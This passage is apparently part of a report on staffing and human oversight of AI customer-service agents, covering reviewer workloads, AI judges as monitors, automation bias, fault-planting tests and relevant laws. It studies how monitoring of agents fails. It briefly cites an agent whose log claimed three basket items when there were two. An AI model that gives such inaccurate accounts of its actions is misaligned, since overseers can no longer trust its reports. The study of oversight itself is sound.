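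Live supervision needs at least one person on duty whenever the agent is running, however few conversations there are. In the example, fewer than 20 conversations would be in progress at an average moment, well within the 50 that Observe.AI assigns to one supervisor. Covering that one seat around the clock takes 720 hours a month, three times the hours needed for all the review, and requires five or six people once holidays and breaks are included. A company that can't afford this could run the agent only when a supervisor is on duty, or allow it to do less at night.

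### Ratios from real companies

Taobao provides the best figures for chat. Its roughly 38,000 workers handle up to a million chats on the busiest days, or about 26 each if everyone worked. Not everyone does, because they are gig workers who choose to work part of the day. Dividing the chats in the experiment by the days each person worked gives about 45 chats per worker per day. At 248 active seconds per chat, that is only about three hours of work, so the 38,000 are not equivalent to full-time staff.

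Other companies instead publish how many people their agent replaces. The chief executive of the payments company Klarna said its agent did the work of more than 853 full-time staff by the third quarter of 2025 and had saved $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reports. Klarna's results for the same quarter show customer service and operations costs of $53 million, up from $44 million a year earlier. The chief executive's claims and these results can both be true if the business grew or if costs other than support staff rose.

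A figure like 853 usually comes from multiplying the number of conversations the agent finished by the time a person would have needed for each. The company in the worked example could use the same method to announce that its agent does the work of 95 people. That figure would have the same weakness as containment, and it wouldn't show how many people still support the agent.

Driverless taxis are a more useful comparison, because their remote staff also help software that gets stuck. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance*, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The company was providing over 400,000 rides a week, which works out to a little under two minutes of assistant time per ride.

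The ratio of staff to vehicles doesn't show how much help the vehicles needed. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered questions from Senator Ed Markey. None disclosed how often its assistants intervened. The ratio would be the same whether assistants were idle for most of a shift or couldn't keep up, so comparisons of agents should also include the number of interventions.

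### What queues do to waiting times

If customers arrived evenly, day and night, the 3,333 hours of escalation work would keep an average of 4.6 people busy. Five workers are too few in practice, because customers arrive in bunches and some problems take much longer than others.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for controlling software agents, applies a standard formula from telephone engineering to this problem. If λ customers arrive per hour, each worker finishes μ per hour and *c* workers are on duty, the average wait is

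*W* = *P* / (*c*μ − λ),

where *P* is the chance that a new customer has to wait at all. It comes from the Erlang C formula. With *a* = λ/μ, the average number of busy workers,

*x* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*),

*P* = *x* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *x*).

In the example, about 28 customers an hour escalate and each worker finishes six.

| Workers on duty | Share of time they are busy | Average wait |
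|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93% | 22 minutes |
| 6 | 77% | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 7 | 66% | 1 minute |
| 8 | 58% | 20 seconds |

Adding a sixth worker cuts the average wait by almost 19 minutes, while adding an eighth cuts it by only 40 seconds. The wait also rises sharply when the agent gets slightly worse. If the share of conversations it escalates rises from 20% to 24%, six workers have a fifth more to do, but the average wait goes from just over 3 minutes to 18.

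The formula assumes that nobody hangs up. In practice some people do, which shortens the queue but leaves them without help. Customers also mostly contact a shop during the day, so the shop would need more workers then and fewer at night.

Besanson concludes that a company can't set its escalation rules separately from its staffing. If the shop's rules send more doubtful refunds to a person, it has to employ more people or accept longer waits. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) also treats the amount of automation and the division of staff between queues as one decision.

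A wait can also make escalation pointless. If a customer wants to stop a delivery and the van leaves in 15 minutes, a worker who answers after 22 can't help. Besanson recommends comparing the expected wait with the time in which the company can still undo the action. When nobody can answer in time, the software should refuse the action by default.

That is a good rule for a large refund the agent isn't sure about, but refusing isn't always the safe choice. If a customer asks to return a table on the last permitted day and everyone is busy, the shop should record the time of the request and accept the return later.

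### When the agent breaks

Ordinary staffing relies on customers having unrelated problems, which keeps the number of people who need help close to its average. But a fault in the agent affects everyone at once. If the AI vendor has an outage, or a bad update cuts the agent off from the order system, every conversation needs a person.

In the example, 139 customers an hour would then reach the staff instead of 28. At ten minutes each, the number of workers busy at an average moment would have to rise from about 5 to about 23. (It might be nearer 19 if the agent failed before customers had told it anything, since the workers would have no failed conversation to read.)

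Eight workers would normally handle the load comfortably, but they can finish only 48 conversations an hour. With the agent down, the queue would grow by about 90 people an hour. After two hours, around 180 customers would be waiting, and the last of them would wait nearly four hours. Once the agent worked again, the eight workers could take only about 20 extra customers an hour, so clearing the queue would take another nine hours.

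An outsourcing firm that shares staff between clients can handle a temporary surge in work from one of them. Sharing staff helps much less if all the clients use the same AI vendor, because a failure at that vendor could create extra work for every client at once.

Waymo's taxis had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm this. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests as the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests backed up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over.

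Waymo had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Afterwards it gave the cars more information about outages so they could proceed "more decisively". That may well be right for traffic lights. But a company that responds to a surge by having its agent ask for help less often is removing a check. It should test whether the agent still needs that check.

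A company cannot keep 15 extra people on standby in case the agent fails, but it can prepare a notice telling customers about the fault, take messages from those who can wait, and train people in other departments to take the urgent cases. It should also practise switching the agent off, since a half-working agent may keep sending customers into the queue.

A fault can also affect everyone without producing a queue. The shop's outdated returns article did this, so more workers on duty would not have helped.

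### What review costs

Having a person listen to calls is slow. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that listen to recordings of a Salesforce phone agent. They estimate that a trained person needs 6 to 8 minutes to score a five-minute call on eight qualities, such as clear speech and natural rhythm. Three people each scoring 100 calls a week would need about 35 hours in total, while the AI judge would cost a few dollars.

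Sayyad and colleagues call this a rough internal estimate. Part of the gap comes from comparing three people with one judge, since a single person would need about 12 hours. The judge would still be far cheaper, and they think it would let them check 1,000 calls a week without adding reviewers.

People would still score two of the eight qualities, where the rubric was unclear, and check 10% of the rest. They would also have to score a sample again whenever the judge's model changed. One newer model ranked calls about as well as the old one but scored two qualities more than a point lower than people did, on a five-point scale. Without a new comparison, a manager might have thought the phone agent had got worse.

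For text, the speed advantage can be smaller. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge with human annotators on summaries of 522 support cases. The judge was about 15 times faster and agreed more closely with an expert on almost every measure. But each summary needed only three yes-or-no answers, which is much easier than working out whether a customer was entitled to a refund.

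AI review is cheap per conversation, but the total can be large. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) puts the cost of a GPT-4.1 judge at about $0.014 per turn. Taobao's chats averaged about seven turns, so judging every turn of 100,000 such chats would cost around $10,000 a month. At $25 per paid hour, the 237 hours of human review in the example would cost about $8,500, so the judge could cost more than the people who check its flags.

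Grading each conversation with a single request of the same size would cut the judge's cost to about $1,400. Having people read all 100,000 conversations would cost roughly $240,000. The judge is still much cheaper for a company that wants to check everything, but the company should compare prices before having it grade every sentence.

A judge's grades can also reduce the number of conversations that people need to read to estimate a fault rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate this from how well the AI's grades predict the human ones. In the simplest case, people read a random sample and the judge grades everything. If *R*² is the share of the variation in human grades that the judge's grades explain, the sample can shrink from *n* to about

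*n* × (1 − *R*²).

A judge that explains half the variation would therefore halve the number of conversations people have to read. For rare faults, the saving can be close to zero. The judge in the example raises so many false alarms that its grades explain only about 4% of the variation, so people would have to read 1,920 conversations instead of 2,000.

### Why a small review team is easy to cut

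If the company dismisses a quarter of its escalation staff, customers start waiting the same day. Dismissing both reviewers saves $8,500 a month, which appears in the accounts, and seems to have no other effect. Containment and the length of the queue stay the same, and the number of recorded faults falls because nobody is recording them.

The benefit of the two reviewers' work isn't recorded anywhere. Suppose the outdated returns article leads the agent to wrongly refuse refunds to 30 customers a week, and the reviewers find it in the second week instead of the tenth. That spares 240 customers, but they don't know it, and the manager sees only that an article was corrected.

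*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work without people. In the example, review takes 7% of the hours, so this isn't a strong objection to it. It is a much stronger objection to having someone watch or approve every conversation.

Reviewers can show part of their value by tracking escalations. If their corrections reduced the share of conversations that escalate from 20% to 18.6%, the escalation staff would save about 237 hours, as much as the review took. A manager can check for that drop in a few weeks. Making the escalation share the team's only target would be risky, because the wrongly refused returns never escalated, so correcting the article would not have lowered it.

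### Can a few people oversee many conversations?

The worked example strongly supports automated checking, because checking the judge's flags takes less time than reading the random sample and finds about 45 times as many serious faults. No affordable number of people could find as many by reading at random.

Vendors expect similar gains in handling conversations. ASAPP's *The new job description in CX* (2025) describes staff who never speak to the customer. ASAPP's AI agent asks them to approve an exception or supply a missing fact, then continues the conversation. In one illustrative scenario, these staff handle nearly three times as many cases an hour as ordinary staff, and the workforce falls by more than half. ASAPP warns that its example chart ignores service levels, so it doesn't account for customers waiting in queues.

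ASAPP also writes that one such person can support several conversations per minute. At three per minute, the person has 20 seconds for each, which is long enough to supply a missing order number but not to read the conversation and notice that the agent has misunderstood what the customer wants.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing software gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. People have too much to read, approve so many requests that they stop paying attention, and lose skills they no longer use. Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures.

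Most of the recent evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from programmers, students and other people using AI for their own work, not from contact centres. A reviewer who grades transcripts all day may stay more alert than a programmer who clicks "approve" between other tasks. But the same decline is plausible in contact centres, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that it can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

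*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when an agent is supervised less, someone still has to decide beforehand what it may do, and someone has to check and repair the results afterwards. The person checking often sees only a summary, which may omit the step where things went wrong. For the shop, a summary such as "customer asked about a return, agent explained the policy" would leave out what the agent actually told the customer, which the reviewer needs to know.

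*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also objects that AI monitors share the risks of the agents they monitor, and that finding a problem doesn't prevent it. Using a different company's model as the judge, as Keeta does, should reduce the shared risk but won't remove it. A judge that reads finished conversations can't help the customers in them, but it can lead to a repair that helps later customers.

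Automated checking makes each reviewer far more productive, but the number of flags still limits how many conversations two people can oversee. If the example's agent grew to a million conversations a month, the same judge would raise 20,880 flags, and checking them would take over 1,000 hours. To keep the work at 104 hours, the judge would have to reduce its false flags from 2% of good conversations to about 0.12% without missing more faults. Otherwise the company would have to hire more reviewers or leave most of the flags unread.

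Those two people also shouldn't spend all their time on flags. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and making sure they keep practising the work they oversee. The company in the example could split its review among eight of its 32 staff, who would each spend about a quarter of their time on it and the rest with customers. It would have to train eight people to use the rubric instead of two, and they would probably disagree more often, but working with customers would keep them familiar with the current rules.

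## Judging whether the staff really oversee the agent

An auditor or client can't tell from a staff chart whether eight people who each spend a quarter of their time on review would catch the agent's next wrong refusal. Asking them is also unreliable, because people are poor judges of whether they would catch such a mistake.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each write six short Python programs with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the visible checks didn't detect. One program, for example, was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Participants repaired the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

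Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of those, the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the fault, but in five of those they looked at the evidence and didn't see what it meant.

So neither a reviewer's confidence nor a log full of activity is good evidence that the reviewer would catch a fault. An outsider needs records that connect the staff's work to actual faults.

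### Five questions and the records that answer them

| Question | Record to ask for |
|---|---|
| Do the staff see the relevant conversations? | Share of justified complaints whose conversation someone had opened before the customer complained |
| Do they have time to judge them? | Time per review, for each conversation |
| Do they know enough? | Results on conversations with known faults |
| Can they stop or change the agent? | Days from report to repair, and a log of pauses |
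| Are they free of pressure to let faults pass? | Share of alerts they dismiss, decisions to overrule them, and the targets that affect their pay |

For the first question, the outsider can pick 20 complaints that the company accepted as justified and ask when a member of staff first opened each conversation. If staff usually opened them only after the complaint, the company is relying on customers to do the monitoring. Some customers leave without complaining, as the furniture customer did on day 20, so the outsider should also check some random conversations against the company's actual policy.

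Time per review is useful mainly for spotting reviews that were too short for anyone to have read the transcript. A 600-word transcript takes about two and a half minutes to read, so if half the reviews lasted 20 seconds, nobody read those conversations properly. A few difficult cases can raise the average enough to hide this. Long reviews are only weak evidence of good oversight. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but they also had to repair the faults they found, which presumably took some of the extra time.

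Staff need to know the work itself more than the technology. In the same experiment, beginners repaired 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These percentages are rough, because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Still, the furniture shop would probably do better with a reviewer who has handled returns than with one who has used a lot of chatbots.

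RingCentral, which sells contact-centre software, recommends measuring "time to intervention", meaning how quickly staff can detect, review and correct a flawed response. The outsider should ask for this figure and, separately, for the time it takes to repair the cause, which can be months longer. The outsider should also ask for the oldest open report, because medians can mislead. If a company repaired nine faults within a day and has left a tenth open for two months, its median repair time is still no more than a day.

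If the log records no pauses in a year, the agent could be very good, or the staff could be afraid to stop it. The easiest way to find out is to ask whoever is on duty one evening to pause the agent and see how long they take.

Pressure is harder to find in a log, but the share of flags that reviewers dismiss can offer a first clue. The AI judge in the earlier example raised 2,088 flags, of which 90 were real faults, so careful reviewers should dismiss about 96% of them. Reviewers who dismissed 99% would have confirmed only about 21 flags and let at least 69 faults pass. An outsider wouldn't know the true number of faults but could have an expert reread 100 of the dismissed flags. If 69 of all the dismissed flags were real faults, the expert would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one.

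That check would reveal the missed faults but not why the reviewers missed them. The reviewers might be tired, or their manager's bonus might depend on a low fault rate. The outsider should therefore read the targets and ask for a record of every time managers overruled staff, as OpenAI's managers overruled their testers in 2025. Without that record, a company can't show that it listens to its reviewers.

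### Three jobs compared

No two companies organise these jobs in quite the same way, but the typical answers look like this:

| | Escalation worker | Reviewer | Conversation designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sees relevant conversations** | Only those that reach a person | A sample, plus flagged ones | Tests, and whatever colleagues send |
| **Has time** | Little, with other customers waiting | Usually, unless there is a daily quota | Yes, but between other projects |
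| **Knows enough** | Knows current rules from daily cases | Depends on recent practice and access to orders | Knows the prompt, perhaps not the policy |
| **Can stop or change the agent** | Can put one case right | Can often only report | Can rewrite instructions, usually with approval |
| **Free of pressure** | Often has targets for handling time | Low grades may embarrass the manager | May have a containment target, and is judging their own work |

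At the furniture shop, the escalation worker knows the 30-day rule best but never sees the wrong refusals. The designer could get the agent's instructions changed within a day, but only if a reviewer noticed the problem and reported it.

The three might oversee the agent together, but only if reports pass between them quickly. None of them oversees it alone. An outsider can test this by tracing several repaired faults from the changed article back to the first person who noticed the problem. If that person is usually a journalist or an angry customer, the three jobs exist but reports aren't passing between them.

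### The case against relying on people

The oldest objection concerns automation in industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest tasks. An operator who takes over from a failing system needs more skill than average, because something unusual has already gone wrong.

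Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. RingCentral makes a similar point about contact centres, where routine questions taught new staff what customers usually mean and when a case needs escalation. A company that launches an agent with experienced staff may therefore have good oversight for a few years and lose it slowly as those staff leave.

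Bainbridge, citing experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A reviewer can tick "yes" down a rubric just as inattentively. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to a supervisor with 50 busy chats on the screen, who has the opposite problem of too much to read.

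Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing water through a valve that had jammed open. The control room had no direct indicator for some of the water levels, so the operators inferred them from a tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers still blamed human error in their headlines.

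Contact centres can create the same mismatch. According to Wang and colleagues, Alibaba assigned each of the agent's chats to a worker, who remained responsible for completing it. Workers had other chats open too, and in the experiment they put less effort into chats with customers who were already angry. If the agent makes a false promise while the worker is writing to someone else, the log will still show the worker's name. Before blaming a worker for a missed fault, a manager should check the same five things an outsider would. If the worker couldn't see the conversation or stop the agent, whoever designed the job is at fault.

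Ben Green objects to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies and found that they require oversight the evidence suggests people can't provide. Worse, having a person involved creates a false sense of security and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad algorithm. Green would require the agency to show first that its proposed form of oversight works.

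This is a strong argument against having someone approve each refund as it comes up. It is weaker against reviewing finished conversations, because a reviewer doesn't need to catch every instance of a repeated fault. If a reviewer reads ten conversations with the same fault and has a 40% chance of spotting it in each, roughly the rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the chance of spotting it at least once is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. But this calculation assumes that the ten readings are independent, and a reviewer who doesn't know that the return period has changed will miss the fault in all of them.

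### How readily people accept an AI's mistakes

Recent experiments mostly support the sceptics, though not completely.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The page showed which answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the correct mark. Half were told that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI had.

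When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave marks that were further from the correct one. The researchers put the difference at 22% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The raw averages, 1.59 points off compared with 1.39, differ by about 14%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference. If the same is true of customer service, reviewers will be slower to correct an agent that wrongly refuses refunds than one that wrongly grants them. Wrongful refusals are where the shop most needs reviewers, because it would notice the money lost on wrongly granted refunds anyway.

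An AI's explanations can make people's judgments worse. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated answers with an AI's help. When they saw a wrong verdict from the AI along with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than people with no help. Showing them two opposing arguments seemed to prevent this.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI was unsure, the kind a company would send to a person. The most effective form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance. People who saw the AI's answers usually adopted the wrong ones. A company that sends doubtful cases to reviewers should therefore let them decide before they see the judge's grade, as Meta does when it has a reviewer and a judge grade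 separately.

Attention also seems to fade quickly. Dissanayake and colleagues included tasks with obvious faults, where a failed check alerted the participant. Participants repaired a hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those figures come from twelve and six people respectively, so the true difference could be much smaller. The result does fit an earlier interview, in which one person told the researchers that they stopped checking once they knew the AI was doing a good job.

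The best counter-example is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which studied people who checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. An AI's help made them more accurate overall. They accepted some of its wrong advice but caught most of its mistakes. It may have helped that they checked one legal requirement at a time, because a narrow question makes it harder to approve a case on its general appearance.

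### What can be done about it

Bainbridge still saw a role for people. The paper recommends alarms for rare events, "even alarms on alarms", and systems that fail obviously, so that people can notice a developing problem. For the furniture shop, this means an agent that says when it can't find a rule, and a regular test call to confirm that a wrong answer triggers an alert.

A better display gives only limited help with oversight. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. The twelve people who tried the new design found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

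An earlier part of the same study suggests why. One participant had the agent order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. A screen that presents the agent's account more clearly can't reveal an error like this, so reviewers need to see the basket itself or, in the shop's case, the refund record.

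Planting faults is a more promising way to test reviewers. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports advice to insert errors into an AI's output from time to time, record whether reviewers catch them, and share the results with the team anonymously. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a machine fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company can avoid this loss of trust by putting old faulty conversations in the review queue, without changing the live agent, and telling reviewers that some of the queue is a test.

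Estimating one person's catch rate precisely takes a fair number of planted faults. A reviewer who catches 24 out of 30 has an observed rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%. The combined rate for a team of eight would be much more precise.

Planting faults also deals with a problem of incentives. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon explain that the more reliable an AI becomes, the more it can cost to keep people checking it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a careful review takes an extra two minutes, worth about $0.83 at $25 an hour, and the company pays a bonus *B* for each fault caught. If a share *q* of the conversations are faulty, the extra care is worthwhile for the reviewer only when

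*q* × *B* > $0.83.

With one fault in 100 conversations, the bonus has to exceed $83. If the agent improves to one in 1,000, it has to exceed $830. But if one conversation in 20 contains a planted fault that earns the same bonus, about $16 is enough. (Few companies would pay reviewers like this, and a large bonus would tempt them to report faults that aren't there. The same reasoning applies to praise or a good performance review.)

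Incentives help people reject an AI's wrong advice. In *Tri-System Theory of Cognition*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people logic puzzles and an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of wrong advice people rejected rose from 20% to 42% in an experiment that offered incentives. Even with incentives, they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

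Telling people what they missed may help as much. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. Participants repaired 28% of the hidden faults before seeing their results and 51% afterwards. They did about as much checking as before, but it was better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone got the feedback and there was no comparison group. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, simple warnings that an AI makes mistakes also reduced over-reliance among non-experts doing a simulated medical task.

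To counter the loss of skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Splitting the review among staff who also serve customers keeps their skills in practice in the same way. These staff also already have a reason to care whether the rules are right.

Giving staff authority over the agent is the hardest response for managers to accept, because staff will sometimes use that authority badly. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. A company that gives its supervisors a real pause button should expect to disagree with some of their pauses, and shouldn't punish the first person who presses it by mistake.

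These measures address the sceptics' doubts fairly well for finished conversations, because the company can plant faults, time the reviews and report the results. They help much less with live chats, because a supervisor with 50 of them can't read them all, however motivated.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk. *Beyond Automation*, an article about medical responsibility, explains that Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-trusting them, and override or interrupt them. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor how it works in practice and to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list in *Beyond Automation* of what a clinician needs (knowledge, authority,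 time, information and independence) is very close to the five questions above.

Most customer-service agents are not high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging whether someone qualifies for public benefits, assessing a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, screening job applicants and sorting emergency calls. It does not include handling refunds for a furniture shop. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, systems used only for customer service are outside the credit category, even at a lender. A bank therefore has no oversight duty under the Act for an agent that explains card fees, but it probably does for one that also decides who can have a loan.

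Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* explains that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because the classification depends on what the system is for. This is sensible given Green's argument, because otherwise a company could avoid regulation by adding a worker who approved everything. Some systems that don't materially influence a decision are exempt, such as those that only do a minor preparatory task.

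The oversight duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through Regulation 2026/1744, an amending law summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start to apply in 2028.

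The duty to disclose took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026. People in the EU must now be told when they are dealing with an AI, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). This covers ordinary customer-service agents, unless they are obviously software. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the agent, so a shop that buys one should check that the notice is there.

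AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami* explains that the rule covers AI intended for direct interaction with people. An agent that phones a hairdresser in the EU therefore has to disclose that it is an AI, but an AI judge that reads transcripts in the background does not. The rule doesn't require customers to be told when a hidden worker does a task they think an agent is doing. Customers would have to rely on other laws for that, such as those on data protection and misleading advertising.

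### A right to reach a person

Some laws give customers the right to a person instead of an automated agent. Spain's customer-service law, Law 10/2025, covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. It forbids them to rely entirely on automated answering and lets customers ask for a person. The law took effect on December 28, 2025, and companies have until late December 2026 to adapt.

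The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, contains an older and narrower right. When software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. Refusing to let a customer return a table would rarely be serious enough to qualify.

Customers in the United States have no general right to reach a person, though there have been proposals to require it. In 2024 the Biden administration announced plans for a rule that would let bank customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it left office without one in force. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, which two senators introduced in July 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI in customer service and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request.

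California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 1, 2026, to chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user could be misled, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. The law excludes bots used only for customer service. It doesn't require a person to read or join conversations, so an operator can comply by using software that detects talk of suicide and displays a helpline number.

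A company can satisfy a right to reach a person without satisfying a duty to monitor the agent, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse.

| Law | Must the company offer a person? | Must anyone monitor the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary customer service | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | Yes, from December 2, 2027 |
| GDPR | Usually, for serious decisions made by software alone | No specific duty |
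| Spain's Law 10/2025 | Yes, on request | No specific duty |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act (proposed) | Yes, on request | No |
| California's SB 243 | No, but it must refer users in crisis to a helpline | No duty to have people do it |

If the furniture shop were large enough for Spain's law to apply, it could connect every customer who asked for a person while its agent wrongly refused returns all week. The customer on day 20 didn't ask for a person, because the agent's answer sounded right. A duty to monitor the agent would be more likely to help that customer, though it wouldn't help an impatient customer reach a person. Customers need both duties, and an ordinary shop in the EU outside Spain currently has neither under these laws.

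### Who pays for a wrong answer

A company may have to pay for what its agent tells people even if it has no duty to monitor the agent. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after the journey. Air Canada refused the refund.

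In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It also found that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the website against another. That reasoning makes it less likely that a warning to double-check a chatbot's answers will protect a company, although a clear warning might lead another court to a different result.

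The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But it based the ruling on ordinary negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. A company with records of regular reviews and quick repairs could defend itself better on that point than Air Canada did, and an outsider needs the same records to judge the oversight.

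The financial incentive is weak, however. Air Canada had to pay C$812 (about US$600), including interest and fees. The two reviewers in the earlier example cost $8,500 a month, so they would have to prevent about 14 such losses every month to cover their cost, and very few customers go to a tribunal over one fare. Liability matters more when an agent's mistakes are expensive, such as wrong information about an insurance policy, or when the same mistake affects thousands of customers who can sue together.

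## Cutting the staff

The two reviewers' $8,500 a month is a small part of what a company spends on customer service. Most of the money goes to the people who answer the chats and phones, so a manager who wants an agent to pay for itself usually looks for savings there.

### How much companies have cut

In July and August 2026, the research firm Gartner surveyed 275 people who run customer service departments. Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, reports that 21% of them had reduced staff because of AI. Those organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of their workforce over 18 months. That is about 3.5% of jobs across all the organisations surveyed, assuming large and small ones cut by similar shares.

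In October 2025, 20% of the 321 leaders surveyed by Gartner (2025) had cut staff. That share had hardly changed in nine months, although agents had improved a great deal.

Both figures probably miss some staff reductions, since a manager who leaves jobs empty may not describe that as cutting staff because of AI. Gartner (2026) reported in April that 63% of service leaders were gradually reducing front-line staff by not replacing people who leave. In the summer survey, 45% had a hiring freeze, and only 20% used forced reductions.

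Contact centres can shrink quickly through attrition. Contact Center Pipeline (2026) puts yearly turnover in US contact centres at 30 to 45%. At that rate, a centre could cut its staff by 16.7% in 18 months without dismissing anyone, by leaving between a quarter and a little over a third of its vacancies unfilled.

In the summer survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to within 18 months. Gartner (2026) forecast in February that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work, "but under different job titles".

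Those are percentages of all 275 leaders. If all the leaders who had rehired or planned to were among the 21% who had cut staff because of AI, then a third of that group had already rehired, and between 52% and 86% had either rehired or planned to, depending on how many gave both answers. The forecast would then be on course. But some of these leaders may have been reversing cuts they had made for other reasons, and those planning to rehire may not do it. The 7% who had rehired are also only about 19 organisations.

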